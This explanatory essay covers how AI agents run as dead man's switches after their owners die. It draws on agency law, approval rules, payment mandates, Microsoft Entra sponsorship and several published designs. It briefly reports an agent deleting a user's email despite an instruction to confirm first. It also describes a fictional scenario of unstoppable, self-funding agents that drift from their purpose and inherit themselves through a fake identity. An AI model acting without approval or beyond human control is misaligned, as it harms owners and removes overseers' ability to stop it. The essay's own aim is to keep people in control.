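In American agency law, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which it "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" (section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement). Dan's lawsuit is such a circumstance. A human assistant who had seen the court papers couldn't justify sending Dan the login on the grounds that Ben had never cancelled the instruction.

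The rule matters most while Ben is silent and the agent has no notice of his death, since that notice would end its authority anyway. Suppose he is in a coma and a supplier raises its prices fivefold. The agent may still have authority to place his monthly order, but it should conclude that he wouldn't want to order at the new price. After his death, the rule is still a sensible test for letters and other acts that need no legal authority.

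Section 3.09 only takes authority away. If the agent concludes that Ben wouldn't want Dan to have the login, it has to stop, but it gets no authority to send the login to the new manager. This limits the damage from a bad guess, because wrongly holding back the login may leave the shop short of stock for a while, whereas sending it to the wrong person gives a stranger control of the account.

The rule does not help with the dinner conversation, because the agent cannot know that it took place. A possible remedy is in another section of the Restatement, 8.09, which requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from its principal and from people the principal has designated. Ben could designate his sister, and her message that he had changed his mind about ghost mode would then count as an instruction. For anything that needs legal authority after his death, she would also have to be his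 executor.

### Literal execution, estimates and referral

The agent could follow the file exactly, do what it thinks Ben would want, or ask a living person. Ben's three instructions would turn out differently under each approach.

| Instruction | Literal execution | The agent's estimate | Asking Ben's sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Dan the login | A rival gets the account | The agent holds it back, if it has read the court papers | She says no |
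| Turn on ghost mode | The agent imitates Ben | The agent probably imitates Ben, because the file is its best evidence | She says no, if she remembers the dinner |
| Send Mom's letters | Both readings fit the words | The agent may choose wrongly without noticing | She knows which letters he meant |

Literal execution does badly here, but it means Ben can tell roughly what will happen by reading his file, and no relative can talk the agent out of a gift they dislike.

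An estimate of Ben's wishes can draw on everything the agent has read about him, which also makes it easier to manipulate. A few forged emails about a quarrel with his daughter may convince the agent that he no longer wanted her to have his coins. An agent allowed only to hold back would then delay the gift, while one allowed to choose another recipient could give the coins to the forger.

Close relatives aren't especially good at such guesses either. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time. Ben can run a similar test on his agent while he is alive by having it predict his answers to twenty questions about his instructions and then marking the results.

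His sister might do no better than 68%, she may take weeks to answer, and she may gain if a gift to someone else fails. But she can phone their mother or ask Dan whether the lawsuit is over, and a court can make her explain her decision.

These strengths suggest a combination in which the agent takes only the actions that the file calls for. It can hold back an action if it thinks Ben wouldn't want it, and it refers any action it holds back to a living person.

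### What Max Brod did with Kafka's papers

Franz Kafka died in June 1924 and left two notes for his friend Max Brod. One asked Brod to burn all his diaries, manuscripts and letters unread. The other, apparently older, spared a few works that Kafka had already published. Brod refused, and published *The Trial* in 1925 and *The Castle* in 1926. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a faithful agent would have burned the papers.

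Brod argued that he had told Kafka years earlier he would never burn the manuscripts, and that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been serious. This is a decent argument, because the choice of executor is also evidence of what someone wants. But the account of that conversation comes from Brod, who greatly admired the manuscripts, and Kafka had put the request in writing twice. An agent with only the written requests would probably have concluded that Kafka meant them.

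Because Brod used his own judgment, readers have two of the best-known novels of the twentieth century. He later published Kafka's diaries too, which Kafka had asked him not even to read. Brod is easy to forgive because the novels are so good. Vladimir Nabokov also wanted his unfinished last novel burned, but his son published it in 2009, and many critics thought he shouldn't have.

Brod's decision not to burn Kafka's papers was much easier to defend than his decision to publish them. Keeping the papers left every option open, including burning them later, but publishing them could not be undone. He could have locked them away and asked other people who had known Kafka what they thought. Similarly, an agent that doubts an order to delete Ben's diaries can keep them, show them to nobody and tell his executor that they exist.

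Brod's own instructions were unclear. After he died in 1968, his heirs, an archive and the National Library of Israel fought in court over what he had wanted done with his papers, which included some of Kafka's. Israel's Supreme Court settled the dispute in the library's favour in 2016.

### Rules for drafting instructions

Ben can do some of this work while he is alive. Suppose each of his instructions has a 5% chance of going out of date in any year. The figure is invented, and instructions that depend on passwords surely go out of date faster than those that depend on whom he cares about. After *t* years, the chance that an instruction still holds is 0.95^*t*, which is about 60% after ten years. If he has ten instructions that go out of date independently, the chance that all of them still hold is about 60% after one year and 0.6% after ten.

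Each instruction therefore needs a *review date*, by which Ben has to reread it. An ordinary check-in doesn't count as a review. The agent could show him one instruction a week and ask whether he still wants it, so each of the ten would come up about five times a year. If the list grows much longer than ten, he will start to answer without reading, which is a good reason to keep it short.

Ben is more likely to catch an ambiguity by rehearsing his instructions than by rereading them, because he already knows what he meant. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes a sandbox in which a simulated agent has to deal with a grieving relative, an impersonator and an unforeseen request. The user then rewrites whatever failed. A rehearsal of "Send Mom's letters" would show Ben the agent sending the wrong letter while he could still fix the sentence.

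An *expiry clause* deals with the reviews he misses. Let *B* be the benefit of carrying out an instruction that Ben still wanted when he died, and *H* the harm of carrying out one that he no longer wanted. If he is certainly dead, the threshold formula from the timer applies again, and the instruction is worth following only while

0.95^*t* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

| Harm if unwanted, compared with the benefit if wanted | Chance that the instruction must still hold | Expiry after the last review |
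|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 31 years |
| Equal | 50% | 13.5 years |
| 4 times as large | 80% | 4.3 years |
| 19 times as large | 95% | 1 year |

A farewell letter to his sister probably belongs near the top of this table and the login near the bottom. The dates should be earlier if the agent can ask someone instead of dropping the instruction.

Section 3.09 also lets a principal and an agent agree in advance when the agent's authority will end, so an expiry date would have legal force with a human agent. Expiry dates are most useful for standing wishes, which have no natural end. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, for example, one participant wanted an agent to keep retouching their photos forever.

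An expiry date can also end an instruction that is still good, for example if Ben dies a week after the date. The agent should therefore pass the lapsed instruction to his executor as a record of what he once wanted, rather than delete it.

People should also give the reason for each instruction. An agent that reads only "Send Dan the login" can't tell when the instruction stops making sense. Ben could write instead: "Send Dan the login for the supplier account, so that the shop doesn't run out of stock. Don't send it if he no longer works there or if we are in a dispute. If you aren't sure, ask my sister and wait. I last read this on 5 October 2026, and it expires on 5 October 2027."

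The agent should use the reason to decide when to hold back. If it treats the reason as permission to pursue the same aim in other ways, it may start ordering stock itself. Ben should also assume that Dan will one day read the reason.

Even this version has gaps. If Ben's sister has married Dan by then, she is the wrong person to ask.

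## Choosing which actions the agent may take and who must approve them

In his note about the supplier account, Ben tells the agent to ask his sister if it isn't sure. He can settle many of these uncertain cases while he is alive by sorting his instructions into three classes. The agent carries out actions in the first class automatically. It announces those in the second, waits, and goes ahead if nobody objects. Those in the third need a *responsible person*, a named living person who approves an action and is accountable for it.

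### Four questions about each action

Ben can sort an action by asking four questions in this order:

1. Whose property or data is it? If the action would spend, hand over, destroy or reveal something that belongs to another person, a company or Ben's estate, a responsible person has to approve it.
2. Can anyone undo it? The answer is yes only if a living person can reverse the action cheaply and without Ben's help.
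3. Whom does it affect besides Ben? If nobody can undo the action and a mistake would seriously harm someone, a responsible person has to approve it.
4. What does a week's delay cost? If it costs little, the agent announces the action and waits for objections. If it costs a lot, the agent acts at once.

The question of ownership comes first because the agent has no right to someone else's money, however long it waits. Once Ben is dead, most of what he owned belongs to his estate, so this question is enough to decide many cases. The other three questions give rough estimates of the harm and benefit in the threshold formula.

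| Action | Whose is it? | Can anyone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Cost of a week's delay | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a relative that Ben has stopped checking in | Ben's | A phone call ends the worry | The relative, briefly | High if he is hurt | Automatic |
| Tell the executor where the will is | Ben's | No, but it does no harm | Hardly anyone | The funeral may be over | Automatic |
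| Pause Ben's scheduled messages | Ben's | Yes | Hardly anyone | A birthday greeting after the funeral | Automatic |
| Suspend the monthly stock order | Ben's | Yes, with one call | The supplier and the shop | An unwanted delivery | Automatic |
| Send a finished farewell letter | Ben's | No | His sister, for a bad hour | Little | Delayed |
| Post a farewell on Facebook | Ben's | Not once people have read it | Everyone who knows him | None | Delayed |
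| Share his travel photos with his sister | Ben's | No, she has copies | Hardly anyone | None | Delayed |
| Close his email account | The estate's | Often not | Anyone who needs his mail | Little | Living approver |
| Pay the shop's staff | The estate's | Partly | The staff and the heirs | High | Living approver |
| Sell assets | The estate's | No | The heirs | Usually little | Living approver |

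Wages are the hardest case. The staff can't easily wait a week to be paid, but the agent still needs approval because the money belongs to the estate. Ben should therefore arrange now for a second person to have the legal power to pay them, so that the agent only has to send that person a reminder.

The classes apply to what the agent does, whatever the instruction calls it. "Close my email account" might involve downloading messages, cancelling a paid plan and deleting the mail, so Ben should classify each step separately. Turning on ghost mode should need a living approver, because nobody can take back the replies sent under that one setting. If Ben can't decide between two classes, he should choose the stricter one.

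Writing the classes into the agent's instructions won't enforce them. Summer Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted her email anyway. If Ben's agent holds his bank login, it can make a payment without approval even if its instructions forbid it. The agent should hold credentials only for actions it may take by itself, and the responsible person should hold the rest.

### What a right to object is worth

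Before a delayed action, the agent sends Ben and his contacts a notice such as "On 20 October I will send Ben's letter to his sister. Reply STOP to prevent this." It shouldn't send the notice to his sister, because she would learn most of what the delay is meant to keep from her.

Let *q* be the chance that somebody stops a mistaken action during the wait. The expected harm falls from (1 − *p*)*C* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C*, so if waiting costs nothing, the threshold becomes

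*p* > (1 − *q*)*C* / (*B* + (1 − *q*)*C*).

Ben's letter confessing an affair had a threshold of 25%, and a seven-day timer with contacts reached only about 7%. If objections stop nine mistakes in ten, the threshold drops to 0.1/3.1, or about 3%, and the same timer is good enough. If they stop only half, the threshold is 0.5/3.5, or about 14%, which the timer still doesn't reach.

The true figure may be closer to half. By this point neither Ben nor his contacts have confirmed that he is alive, and whatever kept them from answering may also keep them from objecting. The agent should therefore announce the action to at least one person it hasn't contacted before, and start the waiting period only when somebody opens the message. If nobody opens it, the action should wait for a responsible person.

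A single objection should stop the action, but the agent should then refer the blocked action to the executor, who can hear the objector's reasons and decide. Otherwise, a resentful brother could stop a letter from ever being sent.

### A living signature for every triggered action

The campaign behind the Alice scenario would use an audit trail to link each automated action to the person accountable for it. Under the API Liability Framework's *Every Automated Action Needs an Accountable Human*, that person could be the developer, the operator or the executive who authorized the system. Nobody would have to approve each action in advance.

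The campaign's rule for dead man's switches is stricter. According to *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, a living executor, trustee or company officer would have to sign every API call that the switch triggers. An API call is a request from one program to another, such as an order to a bank to make a transfer. If the owner has designated nobody, the system must enter a *safe state*, in which it preserves what exists and takes no consequential action.

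The campaign argues that wills and trusts have always needed a person to carry them out. An executor or trustee has to decide whether an instruction is still lawful and sensible, and can be held to account for a bad decision. The API Liability Framework adds that finance, transport and medicine became safer by making people answer for the damage they could do.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone read what they signed. If settling Ben's affairs takes fifty calls, an executor asked to sign each one will soon approve them without looking, or give the agent her signing key. She would still be liable, but nobody would have checked the calls. It would be better to ask her for one signature per decision, such as "pay these four people these amounts", and let the agent attach it to every call that carries out the decision.

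Liability also gives the signer a reason to refuse. A friend who approves an action by a dead person's agent takes on a risk and gains nothing, while refusing usually does her no harm. The resulting bias towards inaction is welcome when the request is to publish company files, but it is a problem when the request is to pay staff their wages.

It is also unclear what a safe state should allow. If Ben's card pays for the server that stores his files, preserving them means paying the bill, and a payment is arguably a consequential action. Ben should write his own list of permitted actions. He might let the agent keep the backups, pay the server company up to $30 a month for six months, and notify the executor, but do nothing else.

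### WAKE and the owner's settings

*WAKE* (Omodaka9375, 2026), a proposal published under the developer's username, takes nearly the opposite position, calling the owner's configured wishes "supreme, even if beneficiaries disagree". A living person must confirm the owner's death but doesn't have to approve what the agent does next.

WAKE has three phases. The first, Vigil, ends when the owner's designated verifier confirms the death. In the second, Eulogy, the agent enters *caretaker mode*. It pauses discretionary work, keeps critical tasks such as bill payments running for a grace period, and delivers the owner's final messages. The owner can arrange for some messages to be held for years, for example until a child turns 18. The agent sets each person's level of access based on whether the owner listed them as executor, beneficiary or memorial contact. It also writes a structured summary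 of what it knows, leaving out subjects the owner wanted removed, such as medical conversations.

In the last phase, Rest, the agent follows the owner's choice to archive everything in encrypted form, distil its memory into structured knowledge and erase everything else, or delete everything.

Omodaka9375's *WAKE Protocol* is published code that an owner can install. It includes 23 tools for an agent to use and 69 automated tests. Its GitHub page lists no releases, so anyone who installs it should treat it as an experiment.

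WAKE protects wishes that the owner's family would rather ignore. Suppose Ben has written a letter to a son whom the family no longer speaks to. Under the API Liability proposal, an executor who dislikes the son could block the letter by never signing for it, but under WAKE the agent sends it regardless of what the executor wants.

The same principle is much harder to defend for deletion, which WAKE allows with "No override. No appeal." If a customer sues the estate a month after Ben's death, the agent's records may be the only evidence of what Ben agreed to, and the agent could erase them on schedule. A setting in a program can't cancel the executor's legal powers. Of the three endings, only archiving leaves the decision open, since the executor can still delete an archive later. Archiving should be the default, and the other two should require a living person's approval.

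Ben can take something from each proposal. His file should limit the agent to a list of actions, and a responsible person should decide whether it takes the riskier ones. She can refuse an instruction but can't add one. The letter to his son would be a delayed action, which needs no signature, so the family would have to object openly and give the executor their reasons.

### When the approver is missing, conflicted or coerced

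Suppose Ben has named only his sister, and she died a year before him. Under the API Liability proposal, his agent would enter the safe state and stay there. It would do no damage, but the letters would never go out and nobody would pay the staff. Under WAKE, nobody could confirm his death, so the agent would stay in Vigil. Caretaker mode starts only after confirmation, so the agent would apparently continue its discretionary work. Starting caretaker mode as soon as the timer runs out would be safer, because a pause is reversible.

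If Ben's sister is alive, inherits part of the estate, and can approve actions with her signature alone, she could approve the sale of his van to herself at half its value. Her liability would deter her only if another heir might notice. WAKE handles this better in one respect, because a dishonest verifier can't change who gets what. But she could still confirm his death while he is in a coma and use her access to read his files. Ben should choose an approver who gains nothing from the action. That may be impossible in a small family, so he could name his accountant for anything involving money.

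A signature given under threat looks the same as any other. Under the API Liability proposal, a criminal who wants Ben's coins has to force Ben's sister to sign for the transfer, and perhaps for several steps before it. Under WAKE, the criminal gets nothing by forcing her to confirm Ben's death, because the coins go to the people Ben chose. But if Ben chose to have his records deleted, someone who wants them destroyed needs only that one false confirmation. Ben could give each approver a duress phrase, which appears to approve the action but puts the agent in its safe state and alerts the other approvers.

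Naming more approvers reduces some of these problems and worsens others. In this invented example, each approver has a 20% chance of being unreachable and a 5% chance of approving something improper, and these chances are independent.

| Approval rule | Nobody can approve a proper action | Somebody approves an improper one |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14% |
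| Any two of three | 10% | 0.7% |

With three possible approvers, approval from any one of them is enough for paying wages, where the main danger is delay. Approval from two of the three is better suited to selling assets, because the main danger there is theft. Relatives may all be unavailable at once if they go on holiday together, and may share a motive for theft if they inherit together, so at least one approver should come from outside the family.

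### Permissions that lapse unless Ben renews them

An approver can refuse a new action, but old permissions that nobody thought to cancel also cause harm after a death. An end date on a permission acts as a dead man's switch that stops the agent's authority. The person renews the permission while alive, and it lapses when the renewals stop, even if nobody has found out about the death.

In a response published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Erik P argues that consent has to be "verifiable as current when an action relies on it". Ben's agent can't get current consent from him after his death, but a recent renewal at least shows what he wanted a few weeks earlier.

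The simplest version is a login key that expires. If Ben's email provider offers one, he can give the agent a key that works for 30 days and replace it each month. He should avoid giving the agent his password, which may keep working for years after his death.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a more elaborate version for payments. Google announced this open standard in September 2025, and it now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. The user signs a *mandate*, a tamper-evident record of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Older guides, such as one from PayPal, refer to cart and intent mandates, names that the current version, 0.2, no longer uses.

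A user who will be absent signs *open* mandates, which set limits on a future purchase. The agent finds something within those limits and signs *closed* mandates for it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then use fixed code to check the purchase against the user's limits. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover the payee, the amount of each payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, and the start and end dates for payments.

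AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. But the expiry field is optional, so Ben can't assume that a mandate will expire. The open mandates in the documentation's examples last one hour. Elsewhere, AP2 describes mandates as long-lived and advises developers to limit their duration and notify the user.

Ben could sign a 90-day mandate that lets the agent place a monthly stock order of up to $400, and renew the mandate whenever it ends. After his death, the agent could place at most three more orders, totaling up to $1,200. It would place about one and a half on average, because he is equally likely to die at any point in the 90 days. A 30-day mandate would cut the maximum to one order, but he would have to sign twelve times a year instead of four.

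AP2 also fails safely in some cases. If a merchant can't check one of the limits, it can ask the user to approve the purchase directly. Ben can't respond, so the purchase doesn't go through. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, and a verifier must reject any kind it doesn't recognize. A developer could therefore add a limit such as "only if the owner has checked in this month" without older systems ignoring it.

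Mandates work much less well for a payment that Ben wants made after his death. Suppose he renews a 90-day mandate every 90 days and his switch has a 60-day timer. The mandate will still be valid at the trigger only if he dies during its first 30 days, a chance of one in three. Renewing it every 30 days would keep it valid, but the agent's legal authority will probably have ended before the switch triggers.

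### Human sponsors in Microsoft Entra

Companies also need to know who answers for an agent when an employee leaves or dies. Entra is Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts, and its Agent ID service gives AI agents their own accounts. Microsoft says every agent identity must have at least one *sponsor* at creation, a person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it still needs access. Sponsors don't need technical skills, because an optional *owner* can handle the configuration.

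Sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This is also a good division of power for a dead man's switch. A worried relative could stop Ben's agent at once, but only someone with more authority could restart it.

When an agent's access has an end date, Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the date approaches. The sponsor can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access, which is the right outcome if the sponsor has died.

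Microsoft's documentation is less clear about what happens to the sponsorship itself. Microsoft states in its governance overview and its guide for administrators that sponsorship passes automatically to the manager when a sponsor leaves the organization. But in its instructions for setting up workflows, it lists "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator has to add. An earlier version of those instructions had only two tasks, both of which sent emails, so Microsoft seems to have added the transfer task later.

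Simform, a consultancy that sells Azure services, concludes that the transfer happens only if an administrator has set up the task and the directory lists a manager for the departing sponsor. It found no documented fallback for a sponsor without a manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* contradicts the first condition, stating that the agents pass to the manager even without the workflows, but that nobody notifies the manager.

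At least one of these accounts must be incomplete. Entra may eventually make the transfer automatically, and the task may just make it happen sooner, but none of the pages explains this. An administrator should assume that the transfer needs configuring, add both the transfer and the email tasks, and try them on a test account. The email is needed even if the transfer is automatic, because a manager who doesn't know about the agent can't supervise it.

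Other Microsoft agents follow different rules. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) describes a rule that an administrator can run to reassign ownerless agents to the previous owner's manager. The rule applies only to agents built with Microsoft 365 Copilot's Agent Builder.

Neither kind of transfer would help much with Alice's agent, because a founder usually has no manager. Her company could instead make a group the sponsor, which Entra allows, so that if one member dies, the others are still responsible.

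Microsoft is also previewing an inactivity policy, which Entradiff summarizes. If an administrator enables it, Entra notifies the owners of an agent identity after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Because the policy measures the agent's activity, it will never flag an agent that keeps working for a dead sponsor. A second preview feature suits that case much better because it can require people to reconfirm periodically that an agent is still needed.

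### The Davis Lu case

Davis Lu, a software developer for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, wrote a switch tied to his own account. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. One piece of his code, IsDLEnabledinAD, checked whether his account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's list of users, and would lock everyone out if it wasn't.

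It did so on 9 September 2019, affecting thousands of users worldwide. The Justice Department reports that the company had put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop that day. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, describes the event as his termination, although both releases give October 2019 as the end of his employment. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison on 21 August 2025. Prosecutors put the company's losses, including those from his other sabotage, at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

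Lu's dismissal set off his code, and he stood trial for it. His death could have set it off too, because the code only checked whether his company account was still enabled. If he had died in good standing and the company had closed his account a week later, the same users would have been locked out, with nobody left to prosecute. An owner should never use an employer's account as the check-in signal, because an administrator can disable it for many ordinary reasons.

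The case is also weak evidence against relying on liability to prevent harm, because Lu was personally liable for what he did and that didn't deter him. But he hid the code, whereas the API Liability proposal would have required another living person to sign for the lockout, and it is hard to imagine anyone at the company doing so.

### Alice's configuration, line by line

Alice could apply the same procedure to her company's agent. In this version she has already appointed two other directors and given one of them the power to make payments from the company's account.

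| Alice's original setting | Under the procedure |
|---|---|
| If I give no sign of life for seven days, start | After seven days, tell both directors that I am silent, and keep the company's systems running |
| Transfer the company's funds | Move no money. Remind the director who can make payments when wages and invoices fall due |
| Revoke access credentials | Suspend my own logins. Leave everyone else's alone |
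| Publish the encrypted data | Publish nothing. Tell the company's lawyer where the files are |
| Act without anyone's approval | Take no other consequential action unless both directors approve it |
| No instruction for a missing approver | If no director answers, keep the backups, pay the hosting company up to $2,000 a month for three months, and do nothing else |
| No end date | All of these lines expire after a year unless another director and I renew them |

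The funds belong to the company, so the first question rules out an automatic transfer. It also rules out publication, since some of the data belongs to customers and employees. Alice may have wanted the threat of publication to deter an attacker, and she loses that protection. If some of the files are evidence of a crime, she can give them to a lawyer or journalist now and let that person judge when to release them.

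The line about credentials changes the most. If somebody is forcing Alice to hand over the company, they will probably use her logins, so suspending her logins does more to stop that person than locking out her staff. The company owns the accounts, so another director has to approve the suspension. The director can approve it in advance, when the configuration is set up, because a living director can withdraw the approval later if circumstances change.

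A director must also approve the hosting payments beforehand, and a mandate limited to one payee, $2,000 a month and three payments would enforce that approval. In many cases, three months is long enough for a court to appoint an executor, and for the executor to vote Alice's shares to appoint new directors if both of her directors have died with her.

This version fails if the two directors are the people threatening Alice. But if she has only lost her phone, the directors get a message and one of them restores her logins.

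## Choosing where the switch runs, testing it and keeping a way to stop it

Alice's new configuration does nothing if the computer that runs it is off. She could run it on a machine she owns, on a server she rents, or on a blockchain, a shared record with identical copies on thousands of computers. These options differ in what would make the switch stop working and who could halt it.

| Location | What ends the switch | Who can halt it |
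|---|---|---|
| The owner's machine | A failed disk, or a relative who wipes the laptop to sell it | Anyone who can switch it off |
| A hosted service | An unpaid bill, or a provider that closes | The provider, and anyone who can log in to the account |
| A blockchain | An empty wallet, until somebody refills it | Usually nobody |

### The owner's machine, a rented server or a blockchain

A laptop is a poor place to run a dead man's switch, because OpenClaw starts jobs only while its Gateway is running, and a grieving family may well shut the laptop and put it in a drawer. But this also means Ben's sister can stop his agent by shutting the laptop, without a password or any knowledge of OpenClaw.

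A rented server keeps running after the laptop shuts down. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that run on machines rented from the hosting company Fly.io, whether or not anyone is talking to them. To stop an agent on a rented server, Ben's sister would have to find out which company he used, and the company may refuse to discuss his account until a court appoints an executor.

Ben can give the server an end date by paying in advance. If he deposits *W* dollars, the server and the model cost *c* dollars a month, and the agent earns *r* dollars a month, the money lasts *W*/(*c* − *r*) months, provided that *c* is greater than *r*. With no earnings, a deposit of $300 at $25 a month lasts a year. If the agent earned $20 a month, the deposit would last five years, and if it earned $25, the money would never run out. Ben's agent earns nothing, so it will stop when the prepaid balance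 runs out, as long as he turns off automatic top-ups.

The company that hosts a switch may also be able to read what is in it. pkg.go.dev's *Afterwords* (2026) describes a switch that encrypts the messages in the owner's browser and splits the key among trustees, so a correctly run server never holds the readable text. *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography* (Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach, defining a switch with two modes, one that releases a secret only to the people its keeper chose and one that provably destroys it. Destruction suits a diary, but if the switch triggers by mistake while the owner is alive, the owner loses the diary too.

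A switch that runs on a blockchain still needs an ordinary computer. A program on Ethereum can't start itself, so something outside has to send it a transaction when the time is up. *killcord*, an Ethereum switch listed on pkg.go.dev and since archived by its developers, required the owner to put money into an account and a separate "publisher" to monitor the contract. If the publisher's machine had failed, the contract would still have recorded that the owner had stopped checking in, but nothing would have acted on that record.

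Some developers advertise the lack of a stop as a feature. Open Skill Index's *k-life* describes an OpenClaw skill with an on-chain timer that has "no human override, no admin backdoor". The timer is also unsuitable for a dead man's switch because the agent renews it, so the owner's death won't trigger it if the agent keeps running.

### DeadAgent

ETHGlobal's *DeadAgent* describes a blockchain switch that developers built at Open Agents, one of its hackathons. The owner puts assets in a vault and writes an encrypted testament that lists the heirs, their shares and any final instructions. A network of "keepers" watches the owner's wallet for activity. If the wallet is inactive for a period the owner chose (90 days in the example), AI agents decrypt the testament, sell volatile assets for stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady price) and send the proceeds to the heirs.

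The demonstration did much less than this. It ran on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network where the coins are worthless, and the developers simulated the keeper job that watches for inactivity. They also sent transactions to specially made addresses to produce transaction records while avoiding possible errors from the test network. Those records show that transactions went through, but not that the sale and the payments to heirs would work.

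Even a finished version of DeadAgent would have a weak test of death. Many people buy coins and leave them alone for years, so a wallet that sends nothing for 90 days may belong to someone who is still alive. A false trigger would sell everything at that day's price and give the money away. Selling assets should require a responsible person's approval, which DeadAgent's design leaves out.

### Agents that go on earning after their owners die

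*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which Hu wrote with Fangting in August 2026, describes an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs. In the story, the owner sets up an agent to trade or sell services on a blockchain. The agent pays for its computing from its own wallet and sends the owner what is left. When the owner dies, none of the keys expire and the agent keeps paying from the wallet. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can revive it decades later by sending it more.

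The agent then drifts, because newer models replace the one the owner chose, its memory fills up, and the market rewards whatever brings in money. Eventually what it does no longer matches the owner's original purpose. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, like domestic animals that have gone wild. A feral agent might do harm by being good at making money, much as free-ranging cats do damage by being good at hunting.

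The fictional remedy is a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on the chain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons. The standard's fictional drafters could not choose termination because the chain has no off switch, and they rejected freeing the agent because nobody would then be accountable for it.

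Hu and Fangting then attacked their own design, using language models to help play both sides. They found three ways to abuse a rule that transfers property on death:

- In a *faked* death, an attacker forges the evidence or bribes the witnesses, and the protocol hands over the agents while their owner is alive to watch.
- In a *suppressed* death, somebody keeps the death out of the registry, and the agents go on working for whoever holds the dead owner's keys.
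- In an *induced* death, somebody kills the owner, because the rule pays out automatically when that particular person dies.

Their fixes resemble the proof-of-death procedure in Hu's other design, and each brings back an institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. None of them stops the last attack in the story, in which an agent buys a false human identity, names it as heir and so inherits itself. Stricter identity checks make a successful fake more valuable. The design also leaves open whether an heir may refuse an agent. Compliance is voluntary, so the agents most in need of an owner could ignore the standard.

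The first two attacks work just as well against a switch on a laptop. Someone who takes over a contact's chat account can report Ben absent, and someone with Ben's phone can keep writing to his agent after he has died. Afterself's token pool creates a small version of the motive for the third attack.

ERC-42424, its death registry and the owners and heirs quoted in the story are all invented. Spore.fun, which the paper cites, is real and launched in 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. They run inside sealed hardware meant to stop even the person who deployed them from reading their keys. Two of the standards that ERC-42424 builds on are also real. One gives agents an identity on the blockchain, and the other is the token-inheritance proposal in which executors can cancel an announced death.

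Spore.fun is decent evidence that an agent can cover its own costs and that its successors can come to behave differently. It is little evidence of what happens after an owner dies, since the paper mentions no Spore.fun agent whose owner had died. A study of the system also recorded agents going extinct. Many ownerless agents may run out of money before they turn feral, although an agent that stopped only for lack of money could start running again.

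Others can still restrict an agent that runs on a blockchain. Websites can delist it, the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze its funds, and data providers can refuse to serve it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* compares this to quarantine. These measures work only if someone notices the agent and several companies cooperate, which would be hard for Ben's sister to arrange. Ben only wants letters sent and an order suspended, so he has no reason to use a machine that nobody can stop. A prepaid server suits him better, as long as he leaves his sister written instructions for shutting it down.

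### How a switch fails without anyone noticing

A broken switch looks the same as a working one for as long as the owner keeps checking in. Afterself could easily break unnoticed, because its published instructions depend on two features that OpenClaw has since retired. They rely on the HEARTBEAT.md file to start each check, and the last step of setup has the owner enter the interval in a heartbeat setting.

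Suppose Ben upgraded OpenClaw and did nothing else. His agent would still chat with him, and Afterself's status command would probably still show the switch as armed, because "armed" is a stored value that changes only when the agent runs a script. But nothing would wake the agent to compare the times, so the switch would stay armed after Ben's death and never trigger.

Owners who used HEARTBEAT.md have to run a repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to migrate, according to OpenClaw's notes on the redesign, *v2026.8.1*. The command turns each old heartbeat into an ordinary job, copies in the supported contents of the file and archives the original. *Heartbeat Guide*, an unofficial manual, warns that the owner must stop the Gateway first, or the command exits with an error and changes nothing.

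The guide describes another problem with some older files, which gave intervals as bare numbers, such as 1800 for 1,800 seconds (half an hour). The repair command reads that number as minutes, so the job runs every 30 hours. If that happened to Ben's checks, the agent would write to his contacts five and a half to seven days after his last message, instead of about four.

The path may also be unavailable to people who installed Afterself early, because the repair command supports only the forms of heartbeat configuration that OpenClaw shipped from July 2026 onward, and Afterself is older than that. If a new HEARTBEAT.md appears after the migration, for example because Ben reinstalls the skill, the repair command keeps the file and reports where it is, but doesn't read it.

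A mirrored copy of Afterself, version 0.1.2, still had the old instructions in May 2026, before the redesign. A later version may have fixed them, so Ben should look for one. If he finds none, he can create a recurring job himself that has the agent run Afterself's checks, then confirm that OpenClaw lists the job as enabled.

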